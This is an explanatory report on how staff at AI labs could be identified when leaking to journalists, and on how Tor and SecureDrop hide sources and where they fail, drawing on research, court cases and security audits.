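# Anonymous submission tools and the risk of exposure for AI lab staff

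## What must a source hide, and from whom?

Anonymous submission tools let a source send information to a recipient without giving a name. The recipient may be a reporter, a regulator or a reporting office inside the source's organisation. Many newsrooms set up these tools after 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents about mass surveillance. Employees of companies that build advanced AI systems can use the same tools.

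Suppose a researcher works at an AI lab with 3,000 staff. The lab's policy calls for testing every new model before release to see whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. The launch date moves forward and the launch team skips the test. The researcher learns this from a two-page schedule on the lab's file server, where someone has typed "waived" beside the test, and from an internal chat channel with a dozen members. She wants to tell a reporter without losing her job.

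### Content, contact and identity

The researcher could try to hide what she tells the reporter, that they communicated, and who she is. The content of her messages matters least in the long run, because the reporter means to publish it. Her identity and her contact with the reporter have to stay hidden even after the article appears, when the lab starts looking for the source.

Encryption protects the content of a message. With end-to-end encryption, only the researcher's and the reporter's phones can decrypt the text, and the company that runs the service passes along data it cannot read. Ordinary email and text messages often sit on a server in readable form. The law can compel the company that runs the server to reveal them, as the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), a support body for reporters, warns in *How Journalists Can Protect Whistleblowers Making ‘First Contact’*.

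A service that carries an encrypted message still has to know where to deliver it, and anyone who handles the data on the way can see its timing and size. This information is metadata, which is data about a message or file other than its content, such as sender, recipient, time, size and location. Stronger encryption doesn't hide it. *Privacy and Data Protection by Design* (2015), a report on privacy engineering, gives the example of a journalist's source inside an organisation, who may be exposed by the fact that the two are talking, even if nobody can read the conversation. If the lab learns that one of the dozen people in the chat channel exchanged messages with the reporter two days before the article, it can probably identify the source without reading them. Hiding the contact requires other methods, such as sending traffic through relays or mixing real messages with dummy ones.

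A source can be identified even if what she sent and the fact that she contacted a reporter both stay secret. If the article gives the date of the schedule and quotes the word "waived", the lab can check who opened the schedule.

### Anonymity and confidentiality

A source is anonymous if the recipient does not know who she is, and confidential if the recipient knows and promises not to say. News stories tend to call both an "anonymous source", though the reporter usually knows the name. For *CoverDrop White Paper*, Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues (2025) interviewed five editors and reporters at the British newspaper the Guardian. They learned that a source who starts out anonymous seldom stays completely anonymous to the reporter, who has to check the claims and may need to confirm that the source works for the company in question. The paper therefore distinguishes staying unknown to the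 reporter from staying unknown to everyone else.

A source who is promised confidentiality depends on the recipient's ability to keep that promise. The US government subpoenaed three New York Times reporters to testify about the sources for their coverage of a presidential jet, a gift from Qatar. It withdrew the subpoenas in July 2026 after admitting legal errors, according to *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times* (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026). An anonymous source doesn't depend on such a promise. Cory Myers, an engineer on SecureDrop, a submission system that newsrooms run on their own servers, said in a talk, *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), that journalists who don't know who a source is cannot reveal it, even under a warrant.

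Anonymity makes a source harder to believe. A reporter cannot easily publish a stranger's word that a lab skipped a test, so a researcher who makes that claim will probably have to tell the reporter something about who she is. After that, she depends on the reporter's promise to keep it secret.

### The investigators and their powers

Deanonymization means identifying someone who meant to stay anonymous, and how hard it is depends a good deal on who is trying. Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues (2020) reviewed real cases in *Snitches Get Stitches* and found that the usual opponent is a medium-sized business or a public body such as a hospital, rather than the intelligence agency that is natural to imagine after Snowden. This opponent is looking for the source among a handful of people who knew the information.

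**An employer has its own records.** The lab owns the work laptops, the office network, the email and chat servers and the file store, and it may have put software on personal phones that staff use for work. It has no power over phone companies, and it cannot read an encrypted message on a phone it doesn't manage, but it can question its staff. In November 2004, two websites published details of an unreleased Apple audio device called Asteroid. Apple's investigators identified and interviewed 29 employees who knew of the confidential slides behind the story. They also searched the company's email servers and checked who had opened a copy of the slides on a secure server. All 29 employees denied sharing the contents with outsiders, and the email search found nothing. *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), the California Court of Appeal decision that describes the investigation, lists traces that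 Apple had not shown it had looked for: copies to a disc or flash drive, printouts, uploads to an outside host, and attachments sent through web mail.

An employer that does not know whom to sue can sue "Doe", an unnamed defendant, and ask the judge for subpoenas to find out who Doe is. Apple did this, and the trial court let it demand records from the websites and from the firm that hosted one site's email. The source and the publisher had probably not thought about the man who ran that firm. After seeing news of the lawsuit, he had already contacted Apple's lawyers to say that many emails in the account contained the word "Asteroid".

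The appeals court stopped the subpoenas. It held that the federal Stored Communications Act does not let a private litigant subpoena emails from a provider, that California's shield law protected the publishers, and that Apple, which had never questioned an employee under oath, had not exhausted its other options. (The publishers might not have been able to help Apple anyway, since neither had indicated that he knew who his sources were.) But the ruling on the provider concerns the content of messages. *Privacy*, a legal guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, explains that the same Act allows providers to give non-content records to private parties, subject to constitutional limits on revealing who a user is. So in a civil case, the Act protects the content of messages, which encryption already protects well, more than it protects the record of who contacted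 whom.

**A state.** American police and prosecutors can demand records directly from the providers. They generally need a warrant, based on probable cause, for the content of recent messages, but a court order or a subpoena may be enough for metadata, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). They can also obtain an order that delays notice to the person under investigation. In November 2026, a federal appeals court blocked one such search, as Tameez (2026) noted in *A federal appeals court blocks the DOJ from searching journalists’ records*. Prosecutors had asked LinkedIn for an 18-month log of journalists' private messages, which would show whom the journalists were talking to but not what they said, and a lower court had forbidden LinkedIn to tell them, according to Yemi, in *Reagan judge delivers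 stinging rebuke over Trump DOJ’s secret records grab*. The appeals court thought the request too broad and ordered tighter limits, but it did not bar prosecutors from obtaining such logs.

Some states can also watch the network. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a hidden messaging channel inside news apps, describes a hypothetical case in which one of 67 civil servants must have leaked a document. A security service that records internet traffic doesn't need to break any encryption to look for the one who downloaded software for Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays so that no single relay has access to both its origin and its destination.

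A state would not normally take an interest in a skipped safety test, but it would in a disclosure about a lab's military work. A company can also complain to prosecutors, since California treats some misappropriation of trade secrets as a crime. The appeals court said Apple had never shown that the Asteroid leak was such a crime.

**An intruder on the recipient's systems.** End-to-end encryption protects a message only until it reaches the reporter's device. Someone who has broken into that device can read the reporter's messages, notes and contact list. Hugenroth and colleagues concede that their system, built for the Guardian's app, offers only limited protection on a phone infected with spyware such as Pegasus, which can record the screen. Myers's argument for anonymity also applies here, because an intruder cannot steal a source's name from a newsroom that never had it.

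A careless recipient can expose a source. SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, written for an early version of the system, lists mistakes by sources, journalists, administrators and developers as a class of adversary, alongside governments and corporations. Fact-checking is particularly risky. A reporter who sends the lab's press office a photograph of the schedule and asks for comment gives the investigators their best evidence before the article is published. In Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues' 2020 model of whistleblowing, a reporter who checks facts with the boss also gives the boss a chance to block the story.

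An internal hotline poses a different problem because the recipient works for the investigator. Psst, a non-profit that helps tech and government workers with disclosures, advises them to consider avoiding internal hotlines, according to GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*.

### The first-contact problem

A source often leaves traces before choosing any tool. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, the US non-profit that maintains SecureDrop, calls this the first-contact problem and gives the example of someone who emails a newsroom about workplace abuse from a computer that the employer owns. The reporter can reply with advice about safer channels, but by then the employer may already have enough clues to identify the source.

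The researcher in the invented case could do herself the same harm without sending anything. On Monday she searches for AI reporters on her work laptop. She reads a newspaper's tips page over the office network, looks up the reporter on LinkedIn from her own account, and reopens the schedule to check the date. On Tuesday she asks a colleague whether the test was really dropped. On Wednesday, at home, she installs an encrypted messenger and makes no further mistakes, but the messenger doesn't hide what she did on Monday and Tuesday. SecureDrop's *Before You Submit* tells sources to avoid their employer's network and hardware and their home internet connection, and to do even the preparatory reading in Tor Browser. It adds that installing Tor Browser leaves traces on a personal computer.

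Jason Reich, a security official at the New York Times, told GIJN's 2021 conference that most people who contact a reporter unsolicited have already compromised themselves. Newsrooms are partly to blame. For the CoverDrop paper, Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues checked 24 news organisations and found that only twelve offered any encrypted way to get in touch, and only three of those linked to it from the front page. The count is several years old, and the Guardian has since built a secure channel into its app. Journalists in the researchers' workshops described a habit that is harder to fix. Conversations start on whatever channel is handy and move to a safer one as they get serious, so an observer who notices the move can infer that something important has come up.

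What a source must hide also depends on who they are. Myers observes that a political insider who regularly talks to journalists can meet one for coffee without seeming odd. If a researcher has never spoken to the press, even a single message to a journalist stands out.

A source who first contacts a reporter over an unsafe channel cannot fully undo the exposure. The Freedom of the Press Foundation suggests that the reporter pass the source to a contact at another news organisation, over a safer channel, so that the story appears somewhere with no recorded link to the source. It warns that an investigator may still suspect someone who has been in touch with any newsroom.

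### Why AI labs are a hard setting

The lab's size protects the researcher less than it seems to. Of 3,000 staff, perhaps a dozen knew about the test. Those dozen are her anonymity set, the group of people any of whom could be the source, given what the investigator knows. Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues found that the anonymity set was usually small, and sometimes a single person, in the files of a British whistleblowing charity.

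A lab also has ordinary reasons to keep detailed logs, since its code and trained models are very valuable to thieves, and logs kept to guard against theft can also be used in a leak inquiry. Jennifer Gibson, a co-founder of Psst, told GIJN that the tech industry learned from Frances Haugen, who leaked internal Facebook documents, to lock down its information and "surveil our employees better". This is an impression rather than a measurement, but Gibson helps whistleblowers and regularly hears from such employees. A Freedom of the Press Foundation lesson for journalism students lists questions about a source at a large internet company: whether the device belongs to the employer or carries its software, whether the workplace network logs activity, and how many people had access to the meeting that leaked, which at an AI lab may be very few.

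The information is also distinctive. A reporter who can name the test, the model's internal code name and the reason for the waiver has clearly talked to someone close to the launch, but leaving those details out makes the story weaker and harder to verify. Many AI researchers publish papers and blog posts under their own names, so an investigator with an unsigned text from the lab has plenty of signed writing to compare it with.

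## How does Tor hide where a message comes from, and when does it fail?

Volunteers run the relays that carry Tor's traffic. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to attack Tor, reports that the network had about 10,000 relays and 3 million daily users in May 2026. Most people reach the network through Tor Browser, a modified version of Firefox.

### Three relays and three layers

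Suppose the researcher in the invented case opens Tor Browser at home and reads a newspaper's website. The Tor software on her laptop picks three relays from a public list, favouring fast ones. These are called the guard, the middle relay and the exit. The software agrees on a separate encryption key with each relay and wraps her request in three layers of encryption. The guard removes the outer layer and passes the request to the middle relay, which removes the next layer and passes it to the exit. The exit removes the last layer and sends the request to the newspaper's website. Each relay adds a layer of encryption to the reply, and her laptop removes all three.

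The guard's operator can therefore see her internet address but not which site she is reading. The exit's operator can see the site but not her address, and can read any traffic that the site doesn't encrypt. The middle relay's operator can see only the guard and the exit. The newspaper sees the exit's address instead of hers.

This chain of relays is called a circuit. Tor Browser changes the middle relay and the exit at least every ten minutes, according to heise online's *Boystown investigations*, but it keeps the same guard for weeks or months. Tor sends data in cells of a fixed size, about 512 bytes, so each cell looks like any other. Anyone watching the connection can still count the cells and note when they pass.

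### Meeting at a rendezvous point

An ordinary website has a public location, and traffic to it has to leave Tor through an exit. An onion service is reachable only through Tor, and its own location is hidden too. SecureDrop's submission pages are all onion services. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)*, describe how two parties who don't know each other's addresses manage to connect:

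1. The newsroom's server picks a few relays as introduction points and connects to them through Tor. It publishes the list in Tor's directory under its .onion address.
2. The researcher's browser looks up the list. It picks another relay as the rendezvous point and builds a circuit to it.
3. Through one of the introduction points, the browser sends the server a request that names the rendezvous point.
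4. The server builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point, which joins the two circuits and passes encrypted data between them.

The researcher and the newsroom each have their own guard, and about six relays separate them. The rendezvous point can identify only the relay on either side of it. The traffic doesn't pass through an exit relay, and it is encrypted all the way from her browser to the server.

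### Watching both ends

Tor forwards data immediately so that web pages load quickly. When the researcher uploads a photograph, a burst of cells enters the network at her guard and a similar burst reaches the newsroom moments later. Someone who records traffic in both places can match the bursts by time and volume without decrypting anything, which is called traffic correlation. Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson acknowledged this weakness in Tor's original design paper, *Tor*, and Tor has never been designed to protect anyone against an observer who sees most of the internet.

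Few observers see most of Tor's traffic. Suppose an observer sees 2% of the traffic entering Tor and 2% of the traffic reaching its destinations. If the two are independent, the observer sees both ends of one in 2,500 circuits (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004). The odds are very different for an observer who has already chosen whom to watch.

| What the observer watches | Share of entry traffic seen | Share of destination traffic seen | Circuits seen at both ends |
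|---|---|---|---|
| A random 2% at each end | 2% | 2% | 0.04% |
| One suspect's line and a random 2% of destinations | 100% of the suspect's | 2% | 2% of the suspect's |
| One suspect's line and one newsroom's server | 100% of the suspect's | 100% of the newsroom's | All circuits between the two |

Guards limit the danger of repeated visits. If the researcher's laptop chose a new entry relay for every circuit, an observer with a 2% chance of seeing each end would have a one-in-2,500 chance of seeing both ends each time. After 1,000 circuits, the chance that the observer had seen both ends of at least one would be 1 − 0.9996^1000, or about 33%. Because she keeps one guard, there is a 98% chance that the observer sees none of her entry traffic until the guard changes. However, 2% of users have a guard the observer can see, and they are likely to be caught eventually.

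Hong and colleagues simulated several kinds of observer, using Tor's relay list of 15 May 2026. An attacker whose relays made up 2.1% of the network's bandwidth saw both ends of 0.09% of circuits. This is higher than the 0.04% expected from multiplying 2.1% by itself, because the attacker had put most of its bandwidth into exits, which gave it about 5% of the traffic at that end. Organisations that carry internet traffic saw both ends of many more circuits without running any relays. The best-placed single network saw both ends of 2.9% of circuits, and the Amsterdam Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic over to one another, saw both ends of 12.9%.

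The observer still has to work out which flows (runs of packets on one connection) belong together. In one of the simulations, an attacker with about 1% of the bandwidth recorded 13,889 flows at the entry side and 36,300 at the exit side within ten minutes. Only 352 of the roughly 504 million possible pairs were real. A method that wrongly matched one pair in 100,000 would report some 5,000 false matches alongside the true ones. Hong and colleagues scored their own method on a scale that combines precision, the share of an attacker's guesses that are right, with recall, the share of targets it finds. The method scored 0.96 out of a perfect 1 when every flow had a partner, and 0.53 when real pairs were as rare as in the simulation.

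This protects the general public far better than it protects someone on a short list. An investigator who could record the home connections of the dozen people who knew about the skipped test, and the newsroom's server on the evening a document arrived, would have only twelve pairs to compare. At the same error rate, the chance of any false match would be below one in 8,000. An employer can rarely see both the home connections and the server, though a state with power over internet providers may be able to.

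### How good the matching has become

In 2018, the best existing correlation method needed about 100 megabytes of traffic from each connection and had to choose among only 50 candidates. In *DeepCorr*, Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr (2018) trained a neural network on 25,000 of their own Tor connections to learn how congestion in Tor distorts timing. Using about 900 packets per connection (roughly 900 kilobytes, less than many phone photographs), it matched 96% correctly, compared with 4% for the older method. The main advance since then has been in scale. With 200,000 flows on each side, Hong and colleagues' method runs about 15 times as fast as its 2022 predecessor on a single graphics card. They conclude that the obstacle to large-scale correlation is now the rarity of true pairs rather than computing power.

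An attacker can also mark the traffic. In *ActiveFlowMark* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a gateway near the user speeds up and slows down the Tor connection in a regular wave, and the attacker looks for the same wave at exit relays it controls. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.65%. A company could mark traffic on its office network, but to detect the mark it would need to control the exit relay the researcher was using. A submission to an onion service doesn't pass through an exit relay.

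Onion services are also vulnerable because anyone can contact them and make them respond. Lee and colleagues set up a test service and, for an hour at a time, alternated between downloading from it for one minute and pausing for the next. They then searched for that pattern in per-minute packet counts based on one packet in every 1,000, the kind of coarse record that internet providers routinely keep. They picked out their server from 12,041 candidates in all 97 trials, though the trials were overlapping hours from three runs and so not fully independent. The attack finds the server, not its visitors. A newspaper may not mind that much, but the attacker then knows one of the two ends of each visitor's connection.

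The obvious defences are to delay traffic or pad it with dummy data, but both make Tor slower or more expensive to run. *MUFFLER* (2025) proposes shuffling and splitting connections. Lee and colleagues suggest that onion services change their internet address from time to time. Neither proposal helps much against an observer who is already recording a particular suspect's internet connection and knows when the document arrived.

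### Guessing the site from one end

Website fingerprinting requires watching only the source's end of the connection. The attacker visits a list of sites through Tor, records the pattern of cells that each one produces, and trains a classifier to recognise those patterns. The attacker then uses the classifier to compare the source's encrypted traffic with them. The owner of a wireless router or the administrator of an office network is in a good position to try this.

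For years the attack did very well in laboratories, but people doubted that it would work on real traffic, which is messier. In laboratory tests, an automated browser loads one page at a time, and the experimenters choose the "other" sites. When Cherubin and colleagues tested the attack on real Tor traffic, its accuracy fell sharply, and it worked only for small sets of sites. Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang (2026), in *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World*, argue that the earlier test put the attacker at a disadvantage because its training data came from exit relays, where the attacker can see which domain someone visits but not which page.

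Shadbeh and colleagues ran a guard relay and recorded the cells of real users as background, without keeping addresses or trying to learn where the traffic went. They then sent their own automated browsers through the guard to 103 chosen pages. The best classifier was trained on visits from Australia and tested on visits from Canada, with ten other page loads for every visit to a chosen page. Of its identifications, 95.6% were correct, and it detected 92.2% of the visits to chosen pages. These figures fell to 93.6% and 90.5% without the guard's ability to separate the traffic of different tabs, which an internet provider cannot easily do. Two newer classifiers that had done better in the laboratory failed almost completely when the training and test networks differed, apparently because they relied on timing.

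The ten-to-one ratio makes the attack look more reliable than it would be in practice. The best classifier found about 94% of visits to the chosen pages when it was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of other page loads. If only one page load in 1,000 went to a chosen page, the classifier would raise about five false alarms for every correct one. Website fingerprinting is therefore a poor way to find a source among all Tor users, though it works better for confirming a suspicion about one person.

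Sites that receive submissions are easier targets than most because an attacker can first separate onion traffic from the rest, and there are far fewer onion services than ordinary websites. *How Unique is Your .onion?* (Overdorf, Juarez and colleagues, 2017) tested three classifiers on the home pages of 482 onion services. Their average accuracy was about 80%, but a combination of the three had an F1 score of 99% for the SecureDrop page of the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog. The researchers had excluded the SecureDrop pages of the New Yorker and the Intercept because they were nearly identical to that page. An attacker might therefore confuse one newsroom with another, but learning that an employee visited any SecureDrop page may be enough. The researchers found that images, scripts and style sheets made pages large and distinctive, and advised site owners to "make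 it small and dynamic". The result is old, and the test assumed that every visit went to a site on the attacker's list, which makes the attack look stronger than it would be in practice.

Tor has since added a feature called Conflux, which splits traffic between two circuits with different guards. Each guard may then see only part of a page load, which makes fingerprinting harder. Conflux doesn't protect against someone watching the user's internet connection, who sees the traffic on both circuits. Shadbeh and colleagues note that it also doesn't yet cover onion services.

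### The German timing analysis

In September 2024, German reporters revealed that police had used timing to trace Tor users while investigating Boystown, a child-abuse site. Moßbrucker and Bongen (2024) had seen documents showing that this worked four times in a single investigation. Their report, *Investigations in the so-called darknet*, calls these the first documented cases anywhere.

heise online reconstructed one of them, partly by inference. The investigators were chatting with the suspect over Ricochet, a messenger that works through onion services. They knew exactly when they sent each message, and they watched several hundred relays, which they had presumably rented, for data of the right size at the right moment. Since the suspect's software kept changing its middle relay, it eventually chose one of theirs, and a middle relay knows the address of the guard. The police somehow knew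 already that he was a customer of O2, a brand of the phone company Telefónica. A Frankfurt court ordered the company to report which customers connected to that guard. The list was probably short, and the police still had to build their case by ordinary means. The suspect received a long prison sentence in December 2022.

The Tor Project, the non-profit behind the software, replied in *Is Tor still safe to use?* (isabela and pavel, 2024). It believed that the suspect had used an outdated version of Ricochet, which the original developers had long since abandoned. That version lacked Vanguards, which makes it harder to find a user's guard through the middle relay. A maintained successor to Ricochet has included Vanguards since June 2022. The Tor Project also complained that it had seen none of the documents.

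Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, had seen some of them. On his site, marx.wtf, he objected that the reply suggested only Ricochet was affected, when two of the four cases involved ordinary onion services of the current type. In October the Tor Project added that, given the dates, those services had probably lacked Vanguards too, but it could not confirm this. Outdated software therefore probably explains the speed of the attack, but it has not been proven to explain all four cases. Better software does not remove the underlying problem, because the investigators exploited Tor's speed rather than a bug.

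A source who opens Tor Browser for twenty minutes is much harder to trace than the Boystown suspect, who stayed online for long periods and received messages whenever the police chose to send them. isabela and pavel also say that short connections are harder to trace. Marx told Linow and Muno (2024), in *Dark web*, that he saw no evidence of a risk to people who use only the browser. But Moßbrucker, one of the reporters, warned in the same article that submission sites are unusually vulnerable to timing analysis. Little happens on them until a source uploads something, and the upload is often large.

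### What the local network can see

An AI lab can detect Tor use on its own network, though it cannot order a phone company to list the customers who use Tor. The addresses of most Tor relays are public, so the lab can search its firewall logs for connections to them. SecureDrop's instructions warn that this can happen long after the session. The logs would show that the researcher's laptop used Tor for half an hour on Tuesday evening, but not which site she visited. If nobody else among the dozen who knew about the skipped test used Tor that week, she would stand out, even though 3 million other people used it that day. Investigators at Harvard traced a student's emailed bomb threat in 2013 in much the same way.

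She could connect through a bridge, a relay that Tor leaves off its public list. Some bridges also disguise the traffic as something else. Moßbrucker recommends adding a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a device's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to another company. Anyone monitoring the office network then sees a connection to the VPN, which may itself be unusual there, and the VPN company can see that she uses Tor. Neither a bridge nor a VPN helps on a work laptop with software that records which programs she runs. If she uses Tor at home, her internet provider has a record of it, which the lab can't get directly but a court can. SecureDrop advises using a busy café that she doesn't normally visit and paying in cash, so that the network she uses for Tor has no record of her name.

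## How does SecureDrop carry a document from a source to a journalist?

The researcher in the invented case can use Tor to visit a newsroom's website without revealing her internet address. SecureDrop adds a way for her to hand over a photograph of the schedule and for the reporter to reply without knowing her name, phone number or email address.

The idea for SecureDrop came from Kevin Poulsen, a senior editor at Wired, who had noticed that WikiLeaks offered sources a secure channel and that journalists had nothing like it. According to the Tow Center's *A Brief History of the SecureDrop Project*, Poulsen wanted to put the system in the newsroom itself, without a middleman like WikiLeaks, and approached Aaron Swartz, a programmer and activist. Swartz wrote the first code for the system, then called DeadDrop, in 2011 and died in 2013 before the first official release. The New Yorker launched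 its version, Strongbox, in May 2013. The Freedom of the Press Foundation took over the project that October and renamed it SecureDrop. Dozens of news organisations now use it, among them the New York Times and ProPublica.

### One submission from start to finish

The researcher begins at the newspaper's landing page, which gives instructions and the .onion address of its SecureDrop. The page is on the ordinary web, so her internet provider can record the visit if she opens it in an ordinary browser. SecureDrop's guide for sources warns readers that their provider may already have a record of their visit to the guide. The developers ask newsrooms to set up landing pages that log as little as possible. In September 2026, SecureDrop (2026) also began warning sources against AI chatbots and against services linked to their identity. This is especially relevant to AI lab staff, because asking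 the lab's own chatbot how to reach a reporter sends the question to their employer's servers.

The source copies the .onion address into Tor Browser. To keep her identity out of the newsroom's records, the SecureDrop software doesn't record details of her browser, computer or operating system. Its pages load nothing from other companies' sites, which might otherwise track her. The developers also ask sources to turn off JavaScript, code that websites run in a visitor's browser, because an attacker can use it against the browser.

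The site then gives her a codename of seven random words, which serves as both username and password. Myers says the words come from a list of about 7,000. That allows 7,000^7 codenames, or about 8 × 10^26, which is far too many to guess. A 15-character password of random letters and digits would be about as hard to guess but much harder to remember.

The codename also protects her if someone later searches her laptop, because she can memorise it and Tor Browser clears the session when she quits. According to SecureDrop's threat model, the traces that Tor Browser leaves won't show which sites she visited unless an examiner gets the laptop while she is submitting. A written copy of the codename is more dangerous, because anyone who finds it can read any replies she hasn't deleted, write to the journalist as her, and show that she visited the site. The developers advise sources to destroy any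 written copy once they have memorised the codename.

She types a message and uploads the photograph, which can be up to 500 megabytes. The server encrypts both with the newsroom's public key and saves the encrypted versions to disk. Decrypting them takes the matching private key, which the newsroom keeps on a different machine, so someone who steals the disk can't read the submissions. The server keeps the date and time of only the newest message from each source. An investigator who obtained the server would have only one time per source to compare with the movements of the dozen people who knew about the skipped test.

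In the original design, the journalist uses Tor to reach a separate, password-protected onion service, logs in with a second code from a phone or security key, and downloads the encrypted files. The journalist then carries them on a USB stick or DVD to the Secure Viewing Station, a laptop that never connects to the internet. The private key is on this laptop, so the journalist can decrypt and read the submission only there. Both computers run Tails, an operating system that starts from a USB stick and is designed to leave no trace of a session.

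The offline laptop protects the newsroom from malicious files, which anyone can upload anonymously. Myers gives the example of a PDF that exploits a software flaw to report that someone has opened it. The PDF cannot send that report from an offline computer, and malware cannot send out other sources' documents.

The reporter writes back to ask which test the lab skipped. The server encrypts the reply with a key it created for the researcher, which her codename unlocks. When she next visits the site, she enters her seven-word codename, reads the reply, deletes it and answers. They can correspond this way for weeks without exchanging contact details. However, the site can't notify her of a reply, so she has to keep checking, and each visit gives anyone watching her connection another Tor session to compare with activity at the newsroom.

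### Why the newsroom owns the server

SecureDrop's current documentation explains that in many recent American leak prosecutions, the authorities secretly obtained messages and metadata from email and phone companies. The journalist and the source could not object because they did not know about the demand. A newsroom that runs SecureDrop owns the server and keeps it on its own premises, so investigators have to serve any legal order on the newsroom, whose lawyers can challenge it before handing anything over. Myers adds that a search of the New York Times, or even of a county newspaper, attracts far more attention than a search of an anonymous data centre.

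For the same reason, the developers don't allow several news organisations to share one SecureDrop. Whoever ran the shared server could receive an order without the organisations finding out.

Owning the equipment helps only if the newsroom will resist demands to unmask sources or hand over submissions, even encrypted ones. The threat model assumes it will, but software can't ensure that. The newsroom also needs two servers, one to run SecureDrop and one to monitor the first and email alerts about problems, as well as a firewall, an administrator who knows Linux, and journalists with time for training. The recommended hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400, which is modest for a national newspaper, but the upkeep may be too much for a small specialist publication that covers AI well.

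### What a seizure or break-in would reveal

SecureDrop encrypts a submission after it reaches the server, so the server briefly holds it in readable form. The server also handles each source's codename at login and the text of messages in both directions. According to the threat model, readable submissions may stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours. The threat model covers version 0.3, an early release, so that figure may have changed, but the current documentation still describes encryption on the server.

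The server's disk stores codenames only as hashes, which are easy to compute from the codenames but impractical to reverse. What an attacker learns depends on whether the server is running and how long the attacker controls it.

| Event | What the attacker gets | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Police take the server while it is switched off | Encrypted submissions and messages, hashed codenames, the time of each source's newest message, the private key for the .onion address | Readable submissions, codenames, sources' internet addresses |
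| Police take the server while it is running | All of the above, plus the contents of memory, which may include submissions from the past 24 hours | Older submissions in readable form, sources' internet addresses |
| An intruder secretly takes full control | All of the above, plus every codename, submission and message that passes through from then on | Older submissions in readable form, sources' internet addresses |

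An intruder who breaks into the server undetected is the most dangerous, because once a source logs in, the intruder has her codename and can use it to decrypt the replies stored for her. Even a thief who takes only the disk gets the private key for the .onion address, and could use it to run a fake copy of the site at the newsroom's address.

Tor hides the researcher's internet address from all these attackers, but what she writes can still help identify her. If her message begins "I was in the launch channel when they dropped the test", an intruder can read that as soon as the server receives it. The lab could then narrow its suspects to a dozen people without tracing any connection.

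### The 2017 flaw

In 2017, engineers at the Freedom of the Press Foundation discovered that an attacker could have taken control of a SecureDrop server while a newsroom was installing it. The installer downloads supporting software from volunteer-run servers. It is supposed to check each package's digital signature, which shows that nobody has altered the package, and to stop if the check fails. The installer had skipped this check for three packages.

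An attacker who intercepted the download could have substituted malicious code. The Intercept, an American news site that used SecureDrop, said the attacker would have had only seconds to do this. The attacker would also have had to know about the flaw, know when and where the newsroom was installing the software, and be able to interfere with its network traffic. Jen Helsby, then SecureDrop's lead developer, said the team had seen no evidence that anyone else knew of the flaw.

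The Intercept still treated its server as suspect. It shut the server down, bought new hardware, installed SecureDrop from scratch and generated new encryption keys, which gave the site a new .onion address. It restored existing sources' accounts so they could log in as before, but recommended that they make contact and then create new accounts, because an intruder on the old server could have collected their codenames. The Freedom of the Press Foundation advised any newsroom with a government among its adversaries to reinstall as well.

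The episode supports part of the design, because a successful attacker could have read documents and messages in the server's memory but could not have learned sources' internet addresses. It is less encouraging about audits, because the flaw was about three years old and so was already there when an outside firm audited SecureDrop in the summer of 2015. A later audit, SecureDrop's sixth, by the security firm 7ASecurity, found one medium-severity and two low-severity flaws, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT Alpha*, and the developers fixed all three.

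### From the offline computer to the Workstation

Carrying USB sticks between two computers is slow, and a journalist has to do it for every batch of submissions, including the worthless ones. SecureDrop Workstation does the same work on one laptop. It uses Qubes OS, an operating system that divides a computer into virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share the same hardware. Malware that infects one virtual machine should not be able to reach the others.

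One virtual machine handles traffic with the server. Others, with no network connection, copy documents to USB drives or print them, and Qubes discards these virtual machines after use. To set up the laptop, the newsroom copies the private key from its old Secure Viewing Station, so the key that decrypts every submission is now on a computer that also connects to the internet. The Workstation left its pilot stage in 2024. In 2026, the Freedom of the Press Foundation replaced the Workstation's application for journalists with a rewrite called SecureDrop Inbox.

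The journalist now depends on software to separate the documents from the internet. *Review of SecureDrop Workstation* (2026), an audit by the German security firm X41 D-Sec, found four vulnerabilities. The developers fixed one that could have let a malicious source obtain another source's document when the journalist converted files for printing. Two others remained unfixed because fixing them requires changing how the server and the Workstation communicate. An attacker who had already taken over the virtual machine that handles network traffic could use them to alter documents on their way to the journalist. The auditors thought none of the four was easy to exploit and that the system would challenge even very advanced attackers. They did not examine the server or the website that sources use.

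A more serious problem appeared in November 2026. SecureDrop's *Advisory* describes a mistake in the rules that connect USB devices to virtual machines. An attacker who already controlled the virtual machine for exporting or printing could have accessed any device attached to the laptop, such as a webcam or a Bluetooth adapter. Malware might have used a Bluetooth adapter to send data out of a virtual machine that was supposed to be offline. An outside researcher reported the mistake and received a $2,000 reward. The developers fixed it and knew of no attacks that had used it.

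The old Secure Viewing Station was an offline laptop, so a mistake in a permissions file could not have connected it to a network, but it relied on busy people following a tedious procedure every time. The Workstation is probably a reasonable trade for most newsrooms, though one that expects attacks from a capable government has more reason to want the laptop's physical separation from networks.

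### The planned end-to-end encrypted protocol

SecureDrop's main technical weakness is that the server briefly has access to submissions in readable form. The Freedom of the Press Foundation and researchers at ETH Zurich have designed an end-to-end encrypted replacement, the SecureDrop Protocol, in which the source's browser encrypts a message before sending it. An intruder who controlled the server, or a court that ordered its seizure, would find even newly arrived messages encrypted.

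Myers's predecessor built a prototype with the protocol from Signal, an encrypted messenger that many journalists use. The protocol requires each device to store keys and keep updating them as a conversation goes on. That works in a phone app, but a SecureDrop source is supposed to leave nothing on her computer and return with only seven words.

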